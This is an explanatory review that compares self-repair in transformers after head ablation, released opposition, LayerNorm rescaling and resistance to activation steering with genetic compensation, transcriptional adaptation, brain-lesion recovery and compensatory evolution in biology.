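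They also tried the method on GPT-2 Small and the sentences about names, with two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit sit late enough to respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with a negative γ, and five of those seven are backup name movers. One of the negative name movers had the strongest γ, at −0.89, and the next strongest was −0.13. Across the ten heads, the dependence was larger where the name movers' output lined up with the weights that set what a head looks for when it attends. So the name movers seem to influence these later heads mainly by changing where the later heads attend.

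In three of the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm could explain at most 4.5 percent of the response for the neurons they audited. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent, because deleting a head tends to shrink the residual stream, whereas Ahmad and colleagues swapped one activation for another, which can even enlarge it. They say that their bound does not apply to deletions.

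The evidence covers one true-or-false task, measured at a single token, and ten heads in a small model. The dose is defined only relative to a matched opposite prompt, which ordinary text lacks, so the law can't yet explain the uneven repair that Rushing and Nanda saw in ordinary text. Because the lines run through averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, a head that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, could still produce a nearly straight line.

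### Removing the heads and their backups together

Geneticists look for backup by deleting two genes at once, and Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do the same with attention heads. They start from a set of primary heads, here the three name movers, and ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary heads already gone. Each head's score is the growth in its effect:

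score = (size of its effect with the primary heads gone) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

The method measures the size of an effect by the squared changes in all the logits, giving more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A head scores high if it becomes important only after the primary heads are removed, and zero if it matters equally with or without them, however important it is. The method needs no labels or knowledge of the right answer, but someone has to specify the primary heads.

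On their prompts, ablating the name movers reduced the logit gap between the names from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. This would count as a negative genetic interaction in yeast, except that the expected joint effect here is a sum rather than a product, because logits add.

The score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best method using only the intact model reached 67 percent, little better than the 50 percent expected by chance. Measuring each head's effect after the name movers were removed, without subtracting its earlier effect, gave 76 percent. When Gong and colleagues instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, the score's accuracy fell to around 40 percent, so the backups respond to the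 loss of the name movers in particular. Holding LayerNorm's divisor fixed raised the original 94 percent to 98 percent, which rules out rescaling as the source of the signal.

A high score doesn't prove that a head contributes to the repair, so Gong and colleagues tested this by ablating the name movers while holding the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model. This reduced the gap by 0.57 logits compared with letting the backups respond. Holding the eight top-scoring heads fixed instead reduced it by 0.90, and doing so for eight random heads reduced it by 0.27, though the random result varied a great deal.

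The results beyond this circuit are weaker. Twelve further tests covered several kinds of head in two tasks. In 11 of them, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method picked completed a circuit better than random heads did. In five of the eight, they also did better than the model's next most typical heads of the same kind, a harder comparison.

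### Backups or released opposition

Double ablation alone isn't enough to distinguish a backup from an opponent. Suppose component A adds 1 to a logit. If component B is a silent backup, it adds nothing while A works and 1 when A is missing. If B is an opponent, it subtracts 0.7 while A works and nothing when A is missing. The table gives the change in the logit after each ablation.

| | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Excess over the sum |
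|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a silent backup | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| B opposes A | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

Whether B is a backup or an opponent, removing A and B together does more harm than their separate effects would predict. Removing B alone distinguishes the two cases, because the logit rises if B was an opponent. Gong and colleagues' score also distinguishes them. Once A is gone, removing a backup has a larger effect than before, while removing an opponent no longer has any effect, so the opponent's score is negative. Heads that only reduce their opposition should therefore rank near the bottom.

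The backup name movers look like backups by this standard, although they were already active in the intact model, where together they added 0.57 to the gap. After the ablation they added 1.68. Because their combined contribution was already positive, the removal of opposition can't explain all of the increase.

The negative slope (γ) that Ahmad and colleagues found in five of the same heads means only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. Whether the head opposed the answer beforehand depends on its contribution at λ = 1, which is own + γ and can be positive. For example, a head with an own term of 0.3 and a γ of −0.1 helps in the intact model and helps more after the damage. "Counterweight" is a fair name for the Qwen neuron but a misleading one for such a head. The dose experiments do support the view that the dependence is in place before any ablation, so nothing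 new has to switch on.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured both kinds of repair in the same model. They used the sentences about names again and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. They then split the effect exactly:

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalization

The deficit is the ablated heads' direct contribution. Release is the drop in suppression from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. The best-known example of such a head is one of GPT-2 Small's negative name movers. Normalization is the part of the repair due to LayerNorm, and backup is the net change in everything else. When ten heads were ablated in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, total repair was 0.97 logits, with 0.32 from release, 0.14 from normalization and 0.51 from backup.

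Release is also limited, because the copy-suppression heads originally reduced the logit gap by only 0.41 and could not restore much more than that by suppressing less. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty or more heads, backup was at least twice as large as release. The backup figure may overstate true backup, however, because it includes every MLP neuron, and some of those could have been opposing the answer and then opposed it less. Even so, the evidence from both GPT-2 models favours a mixture of the two over a single explanation.

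The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, at the point where the ablated heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for slightly more than the full loss. The largest, with 12 billion, made up for only about 0.12 logits. Before the ablation, copy-suppression heads had been reducing the gap by 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest, so the smallest had much more suppression to remove. The other heads also compensated less in the larger models.

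This result comes from one task, and a result on induction heads seems to conflict with it. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating a model's five main induction heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of its gain from repeated text, with the smallest losses in the larger GPT-2 models. But larger models have more heads, so five of them may be a smaller share of the mechanism. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the size of the damage instead of the number of heads.

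A small loss also doesn't necessarily mean that anything compensated. If thirty heads share a job equally, removing five removes only a sixth of it, even if the other heads don't respond. In the four models where removing the five induction heads alone mattered, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the other heads in their group was well over the effect of removing the whole group. This pattern fits parts that depend on each other, as when two genes act in the same chain of steps, whereas backups would produce the opposite pattern.

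Self-repair can also follow damage to the weights. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at very low precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. A targeted weight edit is a different kind of change, but the rest of the network could respond to it in the same way.

### Why an undamaged network has backups

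Wang and colleagues had an obvious candidate explanation for GPT-2's self-repair, because the model was trained with dropout. This technique sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step, so the network must learn to work with parts missing. Dropout would be equivalent to direct selection for robustness, and much stronger than the selection organisms experience, because the damage comes at every step rather than through rare mutations.

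The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied repairs itself even though DeepMind trained it without dropout. This shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though McGrath and colleagues take it as disproving the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2, and comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without it would settle this.

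McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training could also favour robustness because gradient descent might itself break components now and then, a kind of "natural dropout" that would harm networks with backups less. This conjecture faces the same difficulty as the idea that selection maintains genes purely as backups, because a perfectly silent backup has no effect on the output while the primary component works. Gong and colleagues construct an example in which the backup's single-ablation effect and output derivative are both zero. The loss gradient for that backup is then also zero, so training does nothing to preserve it, and later updates made for other reasons can overwrite it. Components would have to break often for natural dropout to preserve such a backup.

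This difficulty disappears if each part has work of its own in the undamaged network. Rushing and Nanda favour such an account, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. In this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, and many layers reduce whatever error is left. When an early head fails to do a task, the signal that the task needs doing is still in the stream, and the next capable head acts on it. Two observations about the backup name movers fit this view well. On other kinds of text, they move names even when the network is undamaged. They also began to move names on these sentences when Rushing and Nanda gave them the stream that the earlier name movers read.

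The hypothesis doesn't cover every computation. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. They suggest that the network may have dedicated heads for these basic operations because every prompt requires them. Some computations may also take too many coordinated steps for a later layer to repeat.

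Opposing components can also have functions of their own. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, because confident mistakes greatly increase the usual training loss. Gupta and colleagues found another possible function, correcting an overshoot. In the four smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell. During training, opposition from copy-suppression heads broadly rose and fell with this overshoot, as one would expect if the heads develop to correct it. But the study observed the training runs without intervening in them, so something else could have caused both. Under either explanation, the opposition improves the intact model, and its reduction after an ablation is a side effect. The part of self-repair that comes from LayerNorm is a side effect of simple arithmetic.

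The case that compensation is a by-product is stronger in transformers than in yeast, because a network trained without dropout has never run with a head ablated, and its training loss doesn't measure how well it would perform that way. Every yeast population has some history of losing genes, so selection for backup can't be ruled out completely.

### Different parts, fixed weights

Backup heads resemble degenerate genes more than redundant ones, because they are different parts whose functions overlap on some inputs. Half of the eight backup name movers normally did something noticeably different from name moving, even on the sentences where they took over. Wang and colleagues remark that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, and that parts are more likely to look redundant when one studies only a narrow slice of what the model does. Yeast genes look dispensable for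 much the same reason when the yeast is tested only on glucose.

Overlap between parts can also shrink over time, as it does between duplicated genes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) follows two heads in Pythia-14M that attend to the word that settles an ambiguous word's meaning. At step 2,000, early in training, ablating both heads did much more damage than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating just one did nearly as much damage as ablating both, so the other was no longer a useful backup.

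The comparison with degenerate genes holds for the backup part of self-repair, which was a little over half of the total in GPT-2 XL with ten heads ablated. Released opposition is more like negative feedback. An opposing neuron cannot do the job of the head it opposes, but when the head's signal drops, the neuron suppresses it less, which restores only what the neuron was removing. LayerNorm's rescaling also differs from degeneracy because it amplifies whatever remains in the stream, including support for wrong answers.

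These effects are not learning, because the weights don't change. Repeating the same ablation on the same prompt would not improve the repair. Resistance to steering during generation happens over many tokens, but it doesn't change the weights either.

After a weight edit, self-repair has therefore already had its effect when the edited model is first tested. If an edit is meant to stop a behaviour and the model still shows it 10 percent of the time, part of that 10 percent may be due to self-repair. That part belongs in R_edited, the baseline for behavioural recovery, which is the amount of the behaviour that further training brings back.

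## Responses that the damage itself sets off

A cell that has lost a gene can change how active its other genes are for as long as the damage lasts. Researchers discovered the best-studied response of this kind while trying to explain why knockdowns often do more harm than knockouts. By 2015, zebrafish researchers had made mutants for many genes they had previously knocked down with morpholinos, and Rossi and colleagues noted that most of the mutants did not match the morpholino-treated fish.

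### Were the knockdowns toxic?

The simplest explanation was that morpholinos are toxic. They can have effects unrelated to their target, and too high a dose switches on *p53*, a gene involved in the response to cell stress. If side effects caused the defects, the genes hardly mattered, as the healthy mutants suggested. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a 2024 review, still attributes many of the mismatches in zebrafish to off-target or toxic effects.

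Rossi and colleagues tested whether the *egfl7* morpholino was toxic by injecting it into fish that lacked the gene. A toxic morpholino should harm these mutants as much as any other embryo. If the harm comes from losing the Egfl7 protein, the mutants should be largely safe, because they have none to lose. The team crossed fish that each carried one mutated copy and injected the embryos, about a quarter of which should have been full mutants. In one experiment, only 3 of the 32 embryos with blood-vessel defects were full mutants, where chance would give 8. At half the dose, only 1 of the 42 embryos with defects was a full mutant.

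The result also counts against the idea that the mutants relied on a leftover, partly working protein, since the morpholino should have reduced that too. A second knockdown method, CRISPR interference, uses a disabled cutting enzyme to block the copying of a gene into mRNA. It lowered *egfl7* mRNA by about 60 percent and caused defects similar to those caused by the morpholino.

Some related genes were more active in the mutants than in the knockdown embryos. Among more than 6,000 proteins, Rossi and colleagues found that only Emilin3a differed significantly in level between mutant and normal embryos. It shares an important functional region with Egfl7 and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. The mRNA of three *emilin* genes also rose in the mutants, but not after either kind of knockdown. When the researchers injected *emilin* mRNA along with the morpholino, significantly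 more embryos escaped the circulatory defects. So the extra Emilin probably helped keep the mutants healthy.

### From a premature stop codon to a more active gene

This response, called transcriptional adaptation, starts with the destruction of faulty mRNA. A cell reads mRNA three letters at a time until it reaches a stop codon, which marks the end of the protein. The *egfl7* mutation deleted four letters, which shifted the reading frame and soon produced a premature stop codon. Cells destroy many mRNAs that have one, a process called nonsense-mediated decay. In the *egfl7* mutants, *egfl7* mRNA fell by about half.

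Fragments of the destroyed mRNA then appear to increase the transcription of genes with similar sequences. These genes often descend from a common ancestral gene, so they often have similar functions too. The process therefore tends to boost genes that can help, even though it doesn't depend on whether they help.

If the decay of faulty mRNA triggers compensation, a mutation that stops a cell from making the mRNA at all should be worse than one that makes the mRNA faulty. El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation* by deleting either a whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where transcription begins. In zebrafish, they compared these "RNA-less" versions of *hbegfa*, *vegfaa* and *alcama* with mutants whose mRNA decayed. Only the mutants with decaying mRNA showed increased activity of a related gene.

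The RNA-less fish also had worse defects. Fish without *hbegfa* mRNA had slow blood circulation, and those without *alcama* mRNA had one elongated heart chamber. Fish with the whole *egfl7* gene deleted had pronounced vascular defects, which the original mutants did not have. Similarly, mouse cells without the *Rela* promoter died more readily when exposed to an inflammatory signal than cells that made *Rela* mRNA and then destroyed it.

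The team also showed that the response depends little on whether the protein is missing. Injecting normal mRNA into four kinds of mutant, which should have replaced the missing protein, did not reduce the response. Cells quickly break down RNA that lacks its protective chemical cap, and injecting such RNA into normal embryos also made the related genes more active. RNA altered to resist breakdown had no such effect.

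Decaying mRNA, rather than the loss of the gene's function, therefore triggers the response. Deleting an entire gene does the most damage but sets off the weakest response, because it leaves no mRNA to decay. A healthy embryo can also show the response without having lost any gene function.

Decay doesn't explain every increase. The fish without any *egfl7* gene still had somewhat raised *emilin* activity. In mouse cells with decaying mRNA from *Actg1*, a gene for one form of the structural protein actin, twelve genes with similar sequences became more active. Five of those genes were also more active in cells with *Actg1* deleted. Some of these increases may be ordinary feedback triggered by the loss of the protein.

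*Transcriptional adaptation in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Serobyan, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2020) reports that the response can even switch a gene on in a new tissue. In this roundworm, the actin gene *act-5* is normally active in the intestine and its relative *act-3* in the pharynx. The researchers linked the *act-3* promoter to a gene for a red fluorescent protein. In normal worms only the pharynx glowed, but in many *act-5* mutants the intestine did too. Because *act-3* is normally silent in the intestine, its activity there must have been a response to the mutation rather than a backup that was already operating.

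### How the fragments reach their target

An mRNA with a premature stop codon decays outside the nucleus, but transcription takes place inside it. This made it plausible that the premature stop codon itself, rather than the decay, was the trigger. In this rival theory, a protein called Upf3a binds to the faulty mRNA before it decays and brings in enzymes that activate the related genes.

One way to decide between the theories is to destroy an mRNA that has no premature stop codon. Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, did this in mouse cells by directing Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA but not DNA, at normal *Actg1* mRNA. Fourteen hours later, the cells had less *Actg1* mRNA and more mRNA from the related gene *Actg2*, while the amount of Actg1 protein had not noticeably changed. In a second experiment, they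 inserted a sequence into *Actg1* that makes its RNA cut itself. This produced the largest increase in *Actg2* yet seen for this pair of genes.

These results favour decay as the trigger, at least for *Actg1*. Xie and colleagues call the response transcriptional adaptation "or at least a TA-like response", because the DNA around *Actg2* became more accessible in cells with a premature stop codon but not after either kind of cutting. Cas13d is a knockdown method, since it leaves the gene intact, but it still sets off the response. The original puzzle should therefore be read as a difference between methods that make the mRNA decay and methods that don't, rather than between knockouts and knockdowns. The *egfl7* morpholino blocks the translation of mRNA, and CRISPR interference keeps the cell from making it, so neither should produce many mRNA fragments.

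In February 2026, El-Brolosy and colleagues identified a protein that connects mRNA decay to transcription. They disabled genes across the genome in mouse cells whose *Actg1* mRNA decays, and looked for those required for *Actg2* to become more active. They had given these cells a normal copy of *Actg1*, so a lack of Actg1 protein could not explain the results. Among RNA-binding proteins, the largest effect came from ILF3, which normally moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Without ILF3, the faulty mRNA still decayed but *Actg2* activity fell, which suggests that ILF3 acts after the decay.

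The team then tested overlapping pieces of *Actg1* mRNA to find which part raised *Actg2*. The effective pieces clustered in a window of 75 letters that closely resembles part of *Actg2*, including a run of 20 letters that matches it exactly. An RNA with only these 75 letters was enough to raise *Actg2* in normal cells. Changing three or four letters in the matching run abolished the effect.

The researchers propose that ILF3 binds to such fragments, which guide it to the related gene. Many genes also produce antisense RNA, which the cell copies from the opposite strand of the DNA, and a fragment can pair with it where the sequences match. ILF3 then attracts other proteins that increase transcription. *Actg2* became more active when the team artificially delivered ILF3 to its antisense RNA, which supports this proposal. But destroying the antisense RNA also raised *Actg2* activity, even without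 ILF3, so there may be more than one route. A fragment of another gene, *Rela*, had no effect when the team put it into cells on its own, although shorter pieces from the same region did.

### How common it is and when it helps

Mellis, Melzer and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of and gene regulatory constraints on transcriptional adaptation in single cells*, estimated how common the response is from published knockouts in mouse and human cells. For each of the 74 genes with usable data, they tested whether its paralogs, the related genes that arose from the same ancestor by duplication, increased in activity more often than randomly chosen genes with similar activity. The paralogs did so for 16 genes, or 22 percent.

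The estimate could be too low or too high. The method detected only one of three mouse genes for which the response was already known, so it may miss many cases. It may also count increases caused by the missing protein rather than by mRNA decay, because comparing knockout and normal cells doesn't distinguish the two. The 74 genes aren't a random sample, because researchers had chosen them to study subjects such as organ development and cancer treatment.

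Mellis and colleagues also cite studies that found no such response in yeast. The yeast deletion strains would be unlikely to show it, because their makers replaced the whole gene and left no faulty mRNA to decay. The buffering in those strains must have other causes.

Some of the best evidence that the response can protect an animal comes from *bag3*, a gene that heart and skeletal muscle need. Diofano, Weinmann and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure*, found that zebrafish embryos with a premature stop codon in *bag3* had normal muscles. Knocking down *bag3* with a morpholino caused severe defects in normal embryos but not in the mutants. The related gene *bag2* was more active in the mutants, and knocking it down damaged their muscles but not those of normal embryos.

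The double loss alone could mean that *bag2* had been a backup all along, a common ambiguity when two genes are lost together. So Diofano and colleagues left *bag2* intact and knocked down *upf1*, which nonsense-mediated decay requires. *bag2* no longer became more active, and the mutants developed the muscle defects, so its normal activity was apparently not enough to prevent them. This isn't conclusive, because nonsense-mediated decay also acts on other mRNAs, but it is much clearer evidence of a response than the double loss is.

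Even these mutants were not fully protected, and they died at a higher rate from nine months of age. The response can also depend on the stage of development. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports the response in relatives of the amyloid precursor gene in human cells that were starting to become neurons, but not in more mature neurons or in the adult zebrafish brain. Serobyan and colleagues note that transcriptional adaptation does not always compensate for the lost function. Because the match depends on sequence, a related gene may become more active without being able to do the lost gene's job.

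Some healthy mutants don't show the response. *Chondroitin/dermatan sulfate glycosyltransferase genes are essential for craniofacial development* describes zebrafish with a frameshift in *chsy1* that grew into fertile adults, although others had reported severe defects after a morpholino knockdown. None of the related genes measured had become more active, and the mutation did not seem to increase mRNA decay. Morpholino toxicity therefore remains a good explanation for the defects seen after the knockdown.

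### Acute and permanent brain lesions

Neuroscientists face a puzzle similar to the knockdown one. They can inactivate a brain area briefly with drugs or light, or destroy it permanently. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that acute inactivation in rats and songbirds could abolish a learned behaviour that survived or soon returned after a permanent lesion of the same area. According to Medical Xpress (2015), the lesions caused the same problems at first, but only very briefly.

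In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) summarize the explanation for the songbirds' recovery. Inactivating a forebrain area disrupted the song indirectly, by disturbing activity in a second area downstream. The song recovered once the second area had adjusted its own activity homeostatically, bringing it back towards its usual level.

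A made-up example shows how this can restore a behaviour without replacing the missing area. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 8. It receives a constant 6 from area A, plus 4 from area B at the moment when the bird should sing a certain note. Its input is 10 at that moment and 6 otherwise, so it fires on time. Without A, the input is 4 or 0, and the neuron never fires. If its threshold then drops to 2, it fires on time again. The bird needed A at first, but A carried no information about when to sing. Neuroscientists call an area like A permissive, and they call an area like B, which supplies the necessary information, instructive.

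On this account, acute inactivation looks worse because it ends before neurons can adjust. The trigger also differs from that of transcriptional adaptation. A neuron adjusts because its activity has changed, and that change is part of the malfunction. The adjustment corrects the neuron's activity level, not the behaviour, so it helps only if the missing area was permissive.

Behavior can recover without the whole circuit returning to its old state. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds in which researchers permanently silenced many inhibitory neurons in a song area. The birds' song was badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original. Some abnormal neural activity remained, including a lower firing rate of single neurons while the birds were in the dark.

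A lesion might also look milder than acute inactivation for other reasons. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, point out that temporary methods usually leave some activity behind, and that connected areas may treat it as a valid signal even if it carries no useful information. They also doubt that recovery proves an area was permissive, because other circuits could take over from an instructive one. Sometimes the other circuit can already do the task. *Methods matter* gives the example of eye movements, for which animals can use either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus. Destroying one causes only a temporary deficit, while destroying both causes a lasting one.

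Quintana and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in 13 mice trained to detect faint visual patterns. They first used light to silence the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials, which made the mice much worse at the task. Then they kept it silenced throughout each daily session, and the mice had largely recovered by the first full day. Finally, they went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned on the first day.

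Quintana and colleagues conclude that the mice had learned to use other circuits when the visual cortex was unavailable, and went back to using it when they could. If a downstream area had instead adjusted so that it no longer needed the visual cortex, the mice should have coped with the final stage. That adjustment could have worn off between sessions, when the visual cortex was active again, but then the mice should have started each fully silenced session badly, and they didn't.

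This kind of recovery is closer to retraining than to a response set off by damage, since the mice kept practising the task. The same seems true of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Mice recovered from losing it within about two days, but only with experience of the task. A hearing study cited by Quintana and colleagues fits a damage response better. Mice could again tell tones apart a few hours after a lesion of the auditory cortex, but they didn't recover when researchers silenced the area with light for the same length of time. Physical injury may therefore set off some compensation that a loss of activity alone does not.

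### Why a forward pass has no equivalent

Transcriptional adaptation depends on fragments of faulty mRNA. They are left when the cell destroys the mRNA, and they act on other genes whether or not any protein is missing. Nothing comparable happens in a forward pass, the single run through a transformer's layers that produces the prediction for the next token. After an ablation, later layers can react to what is missing from the stream or to the unusual values that remain, but there is no separate product that could change how other components work.

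An ablation leaves no lasting trace, because the weights stay fixed. Some component might happen to react to abnormal activations, and *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their own activations. That reaction would still be a form of self-repair.

This changes when a model writes a longer text, because each new token depends on the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. An intervention can therefore change the text in a way that affects everything the model writes afterwards.

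### Resistance to steering in language models

McKenzie and colleagues studied what happens when such a trace builds up. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. They took their directions from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into a large number of features, or latents, many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards a latent for body positions. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation of probability, even though the steering was still on.

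They ran 4,877 trials like this on Llama-3.3-70B, using 38 questions and many latents unrelated to them. They tuned the strength of each latent so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model scored the attempts and counted a new one whenever the text explicitly started again. Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4 percent of responses and improved in about half of those, or 3.8 percent of all responses. Four smaller models improved on their first attempt in less than 1 percent. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

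Explicit recovery does occur, but rarely. The figure excludes responses that drifted back to the topic with no explicit acknowledgment. The five models differ in architecture and training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are generally more resistant.

To look for internal causes, the researchers compared the model's activations on matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers, and found 26 latents that distinguished the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, a relative fall of 25 percent. Successful recoveries fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Zeroing random latents with similar activity did not reduce them. On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 latents cut successful recoveries by 30 to 45 percent.

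These latents contribute to restarts, but they aren't a detector of internal damage. Only about half were more active when the text was off-topic, and the others showed the opposite pattern. Most restarts still happened without them.

McKenzie and colleagues also took the beginnings of steered responses and gave them to the same model without steering, as if it had already written them. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched comparison. Its restarts succeeded about 95 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the steered model. Off-topic text is thus enough to set off a restart without an internal detector, and ongoing steering mostly hinders recovery.

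This closely parallels the experiment on zebrafish embryos that received unprotected RNA. In both cases, researchers gave an intact system the trace that damage leaves, and this produced the response. However, mRNA fragments don't show whether the animal is healthy, while off-topic text is the failure itself. In this respect, restarting is more like homeostasis in the brain, where a change in activity triggers its own correction.

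After the restart, the model stays on topic better than before even though the steering continues, which is harder to explain. Recent relevant text could be keeping it on topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic passage of the same length as the text after a restart and let it continue. The continuations scored 30.4, compared with 8.7 without the passage. The text that the model had written after restarting scored 54.5. They conclude that relevant context explains about half of the improvement. The rest might come from internal mechanisms, or the model's own correction might be more effective context than an ordinary passage.

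The comparison may also be biased towards the model's own text. The paper counts a case as resistance only if the later attempt scored higher than the first. If its 447 cases met that definition, they were selected for success, unlike the new continuations, so the unexplained half could be smaller than it looks.

Instructions can make restarts much more common. When Llama-3.3-70B was prompted to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, the share of responses with several attempts rose from 7.4 to 31.7 percent. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction, it also restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

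Error correction during generation is the closest these models come to a damage-triggered response, but it requires the error to appear in the text as something the model treats as a mistake. An obvious example is text about body positions in an answer about probability. McKenzie and colleagues have not tested steering towards harmful content or away from honesty, where the altered text might look like a good answer. Any correction also leaves the weights unchanged and lasts only while the text that prompted it remains in the model's context, so it does not carry over to a new conversation.

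## How populations recover from a lost gene over generations

A mutant fish can make a related gene more active without changing its DNA, just as a language model can restart an answer without changing its weights. Over many generations, though, a population's DNA can change. New mutations arise at random, and those that help their carriers grow faster become more common. When such mutations make up for the harm from an earlier one, biologists call the process compensatory evolution.

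Recovery over generations is the closest biological counterpart to training a network further after an edit. In both cases the stored parameters change, and changes that improve the population's growth or lower the network's loss tend to last. Canalization also keeps an outcome steady, but it acts during the development of one organism whose genome stays the same, so it is more like self-repair.

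### Undoing a mutation or working around it

A population can recover from a harmful mutation through true reversion, in which a second mutation restores the original sequence. It can also recover through a suppressor, a mutation at another site, in the same gene or a different one, that reduces the harm.

Usually very few mutations can reverse a given genetic change, while many can suppress its effects. In *Compensatory evolution facilitates loss of prfB autoregulation in Pseudomonas fluorescens SBW25*, Lim, Bertels and colleagues (2026) changed one letter of *prfB*, a gene for a protein that bacteria need to finish making other proteins. The gene has a stop codon near its beginning, and the cell makes the full protein only when its translation machinery slips forward by one letter at that point. The change made this slip rarer, so the cells had too little of the protein and grew poorly.

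The team then let many populations evolve and examined 34 recovered isolates. None had regained the original letter. Four had lost a letter in *prfB* just before the stop codon, so the translation machinery no longer had to slip. These four grew normally again, but they could no longer adjust how much of the protein they made. The other 30 had mutations in other genes, 28 of them in *rsmA*, which helps to assemble the translation machinery. Deleting *rsmA* from the original mutant improved its growth, even though the protein remained barely detectable.

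Pennings, Ogbunugafor and Hershberg (2022), in *Reversion is most likely under high mutation supply*, simulated this competition in a population of 10,000 bacteria with a mutation that reduces fitness by 15 percent. One further mutation can reverse it, and 100 others can each remove half of the cost. If N is the population size and μ the chance that a given site mutates in one generation, then

reversions per generation = Nμ
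compensatory mutations per generation = 100Nμ

When Nμ (population size times mutation rate) is 0.01, a reversion arises about once every 100 generations and a compensatory mutation about once per generation, so compensation usually takes over first. When Nμ is 0.1, a reversion usually arises early enough to take over instead, because it restores full fitness. But reversion becomes much less likely if even one compensatory mutation also restores full fitness.

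Because deleting an entire gene rules out reversion, experiments with deletions measure what the rest of the genome can do.

### Four hundred generations without a gene

In *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution* (2014), Szamecz, Boross and colleagues ran such an experiment with 187 strains from the yeast deletion collection, all of which grew at least 10 percent more slowly than normal yeast. They started four populations from each strain, 748 in total, and moved a small sample of each population into fresh medium every two days for 104 days, or about 400 generations. They did the same with 22 control populations of yeast that grew normally.

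Fitness, measured by growth rate, rose by an average of 5 percent in the controls and 23 percent in the deletion strains. The researchers counted a population as compensated if its growth had improved significantly and the improvement was larger than would be expected in 95 percent of control populations. By this standard, 68 percent of the strains recovered in at least one of their four populations. This criterion is generous, because with four populations each, up to 19 percent of strains could pass even if they improved no more than the controls. But chance can explain only a modest part of the 68 percent. The strains that had grown most slowly at the start were the most likely to recover.

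Szamecz and colleagues sequenced one clone from each of 41 evolved populations, covering 14 different gene deletions. On average, a clone had six new single-letter mutations and 0.5 small insertions or deletions. In 22 percent of clones, a large stretch of a chromosome or a whole chromosome had been duplicated. Across the clones, 21 mutations created a premature stop codon, each probably disabling another gene.

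Populations that lost the same gene mostly recovered through different mutations. Two clones descended from the same strain shared only 5.3 percent of their mutated genes, compared with 0.1 percent for clones from different strains. But the mutations tended to fall in genes related to the lost one. If the deleted gene coded for part of a protein complex, mutations occurred in genes for other parts of that complex ten times as often as expected by chance.

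Strains whose missing gene had a duplicate were no more likely to recover than other strains. Only one deletion, that of *RPL6B*, clearly led to extra copies of a duplicate. All three clones sequenced from that strain had gained another copy of the region containing *RPL6A*, the near-identical partner of *RPL6B*. The backups that soften the immediate effect of a deletion are therefore a poor guide to how a population will recover later.

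### Growth without the old mechanism

A cell can return to normal growth without working as it did before. Szamecz and colleagues measured gene activity in eight of the deletion strains before and after evolution. Each deletion had changed the activity of 81 to 588 genes. Growth improved substantially, but in all but one strain, only about 10 to 30 percent of those genes returned significantly towards normal activity.

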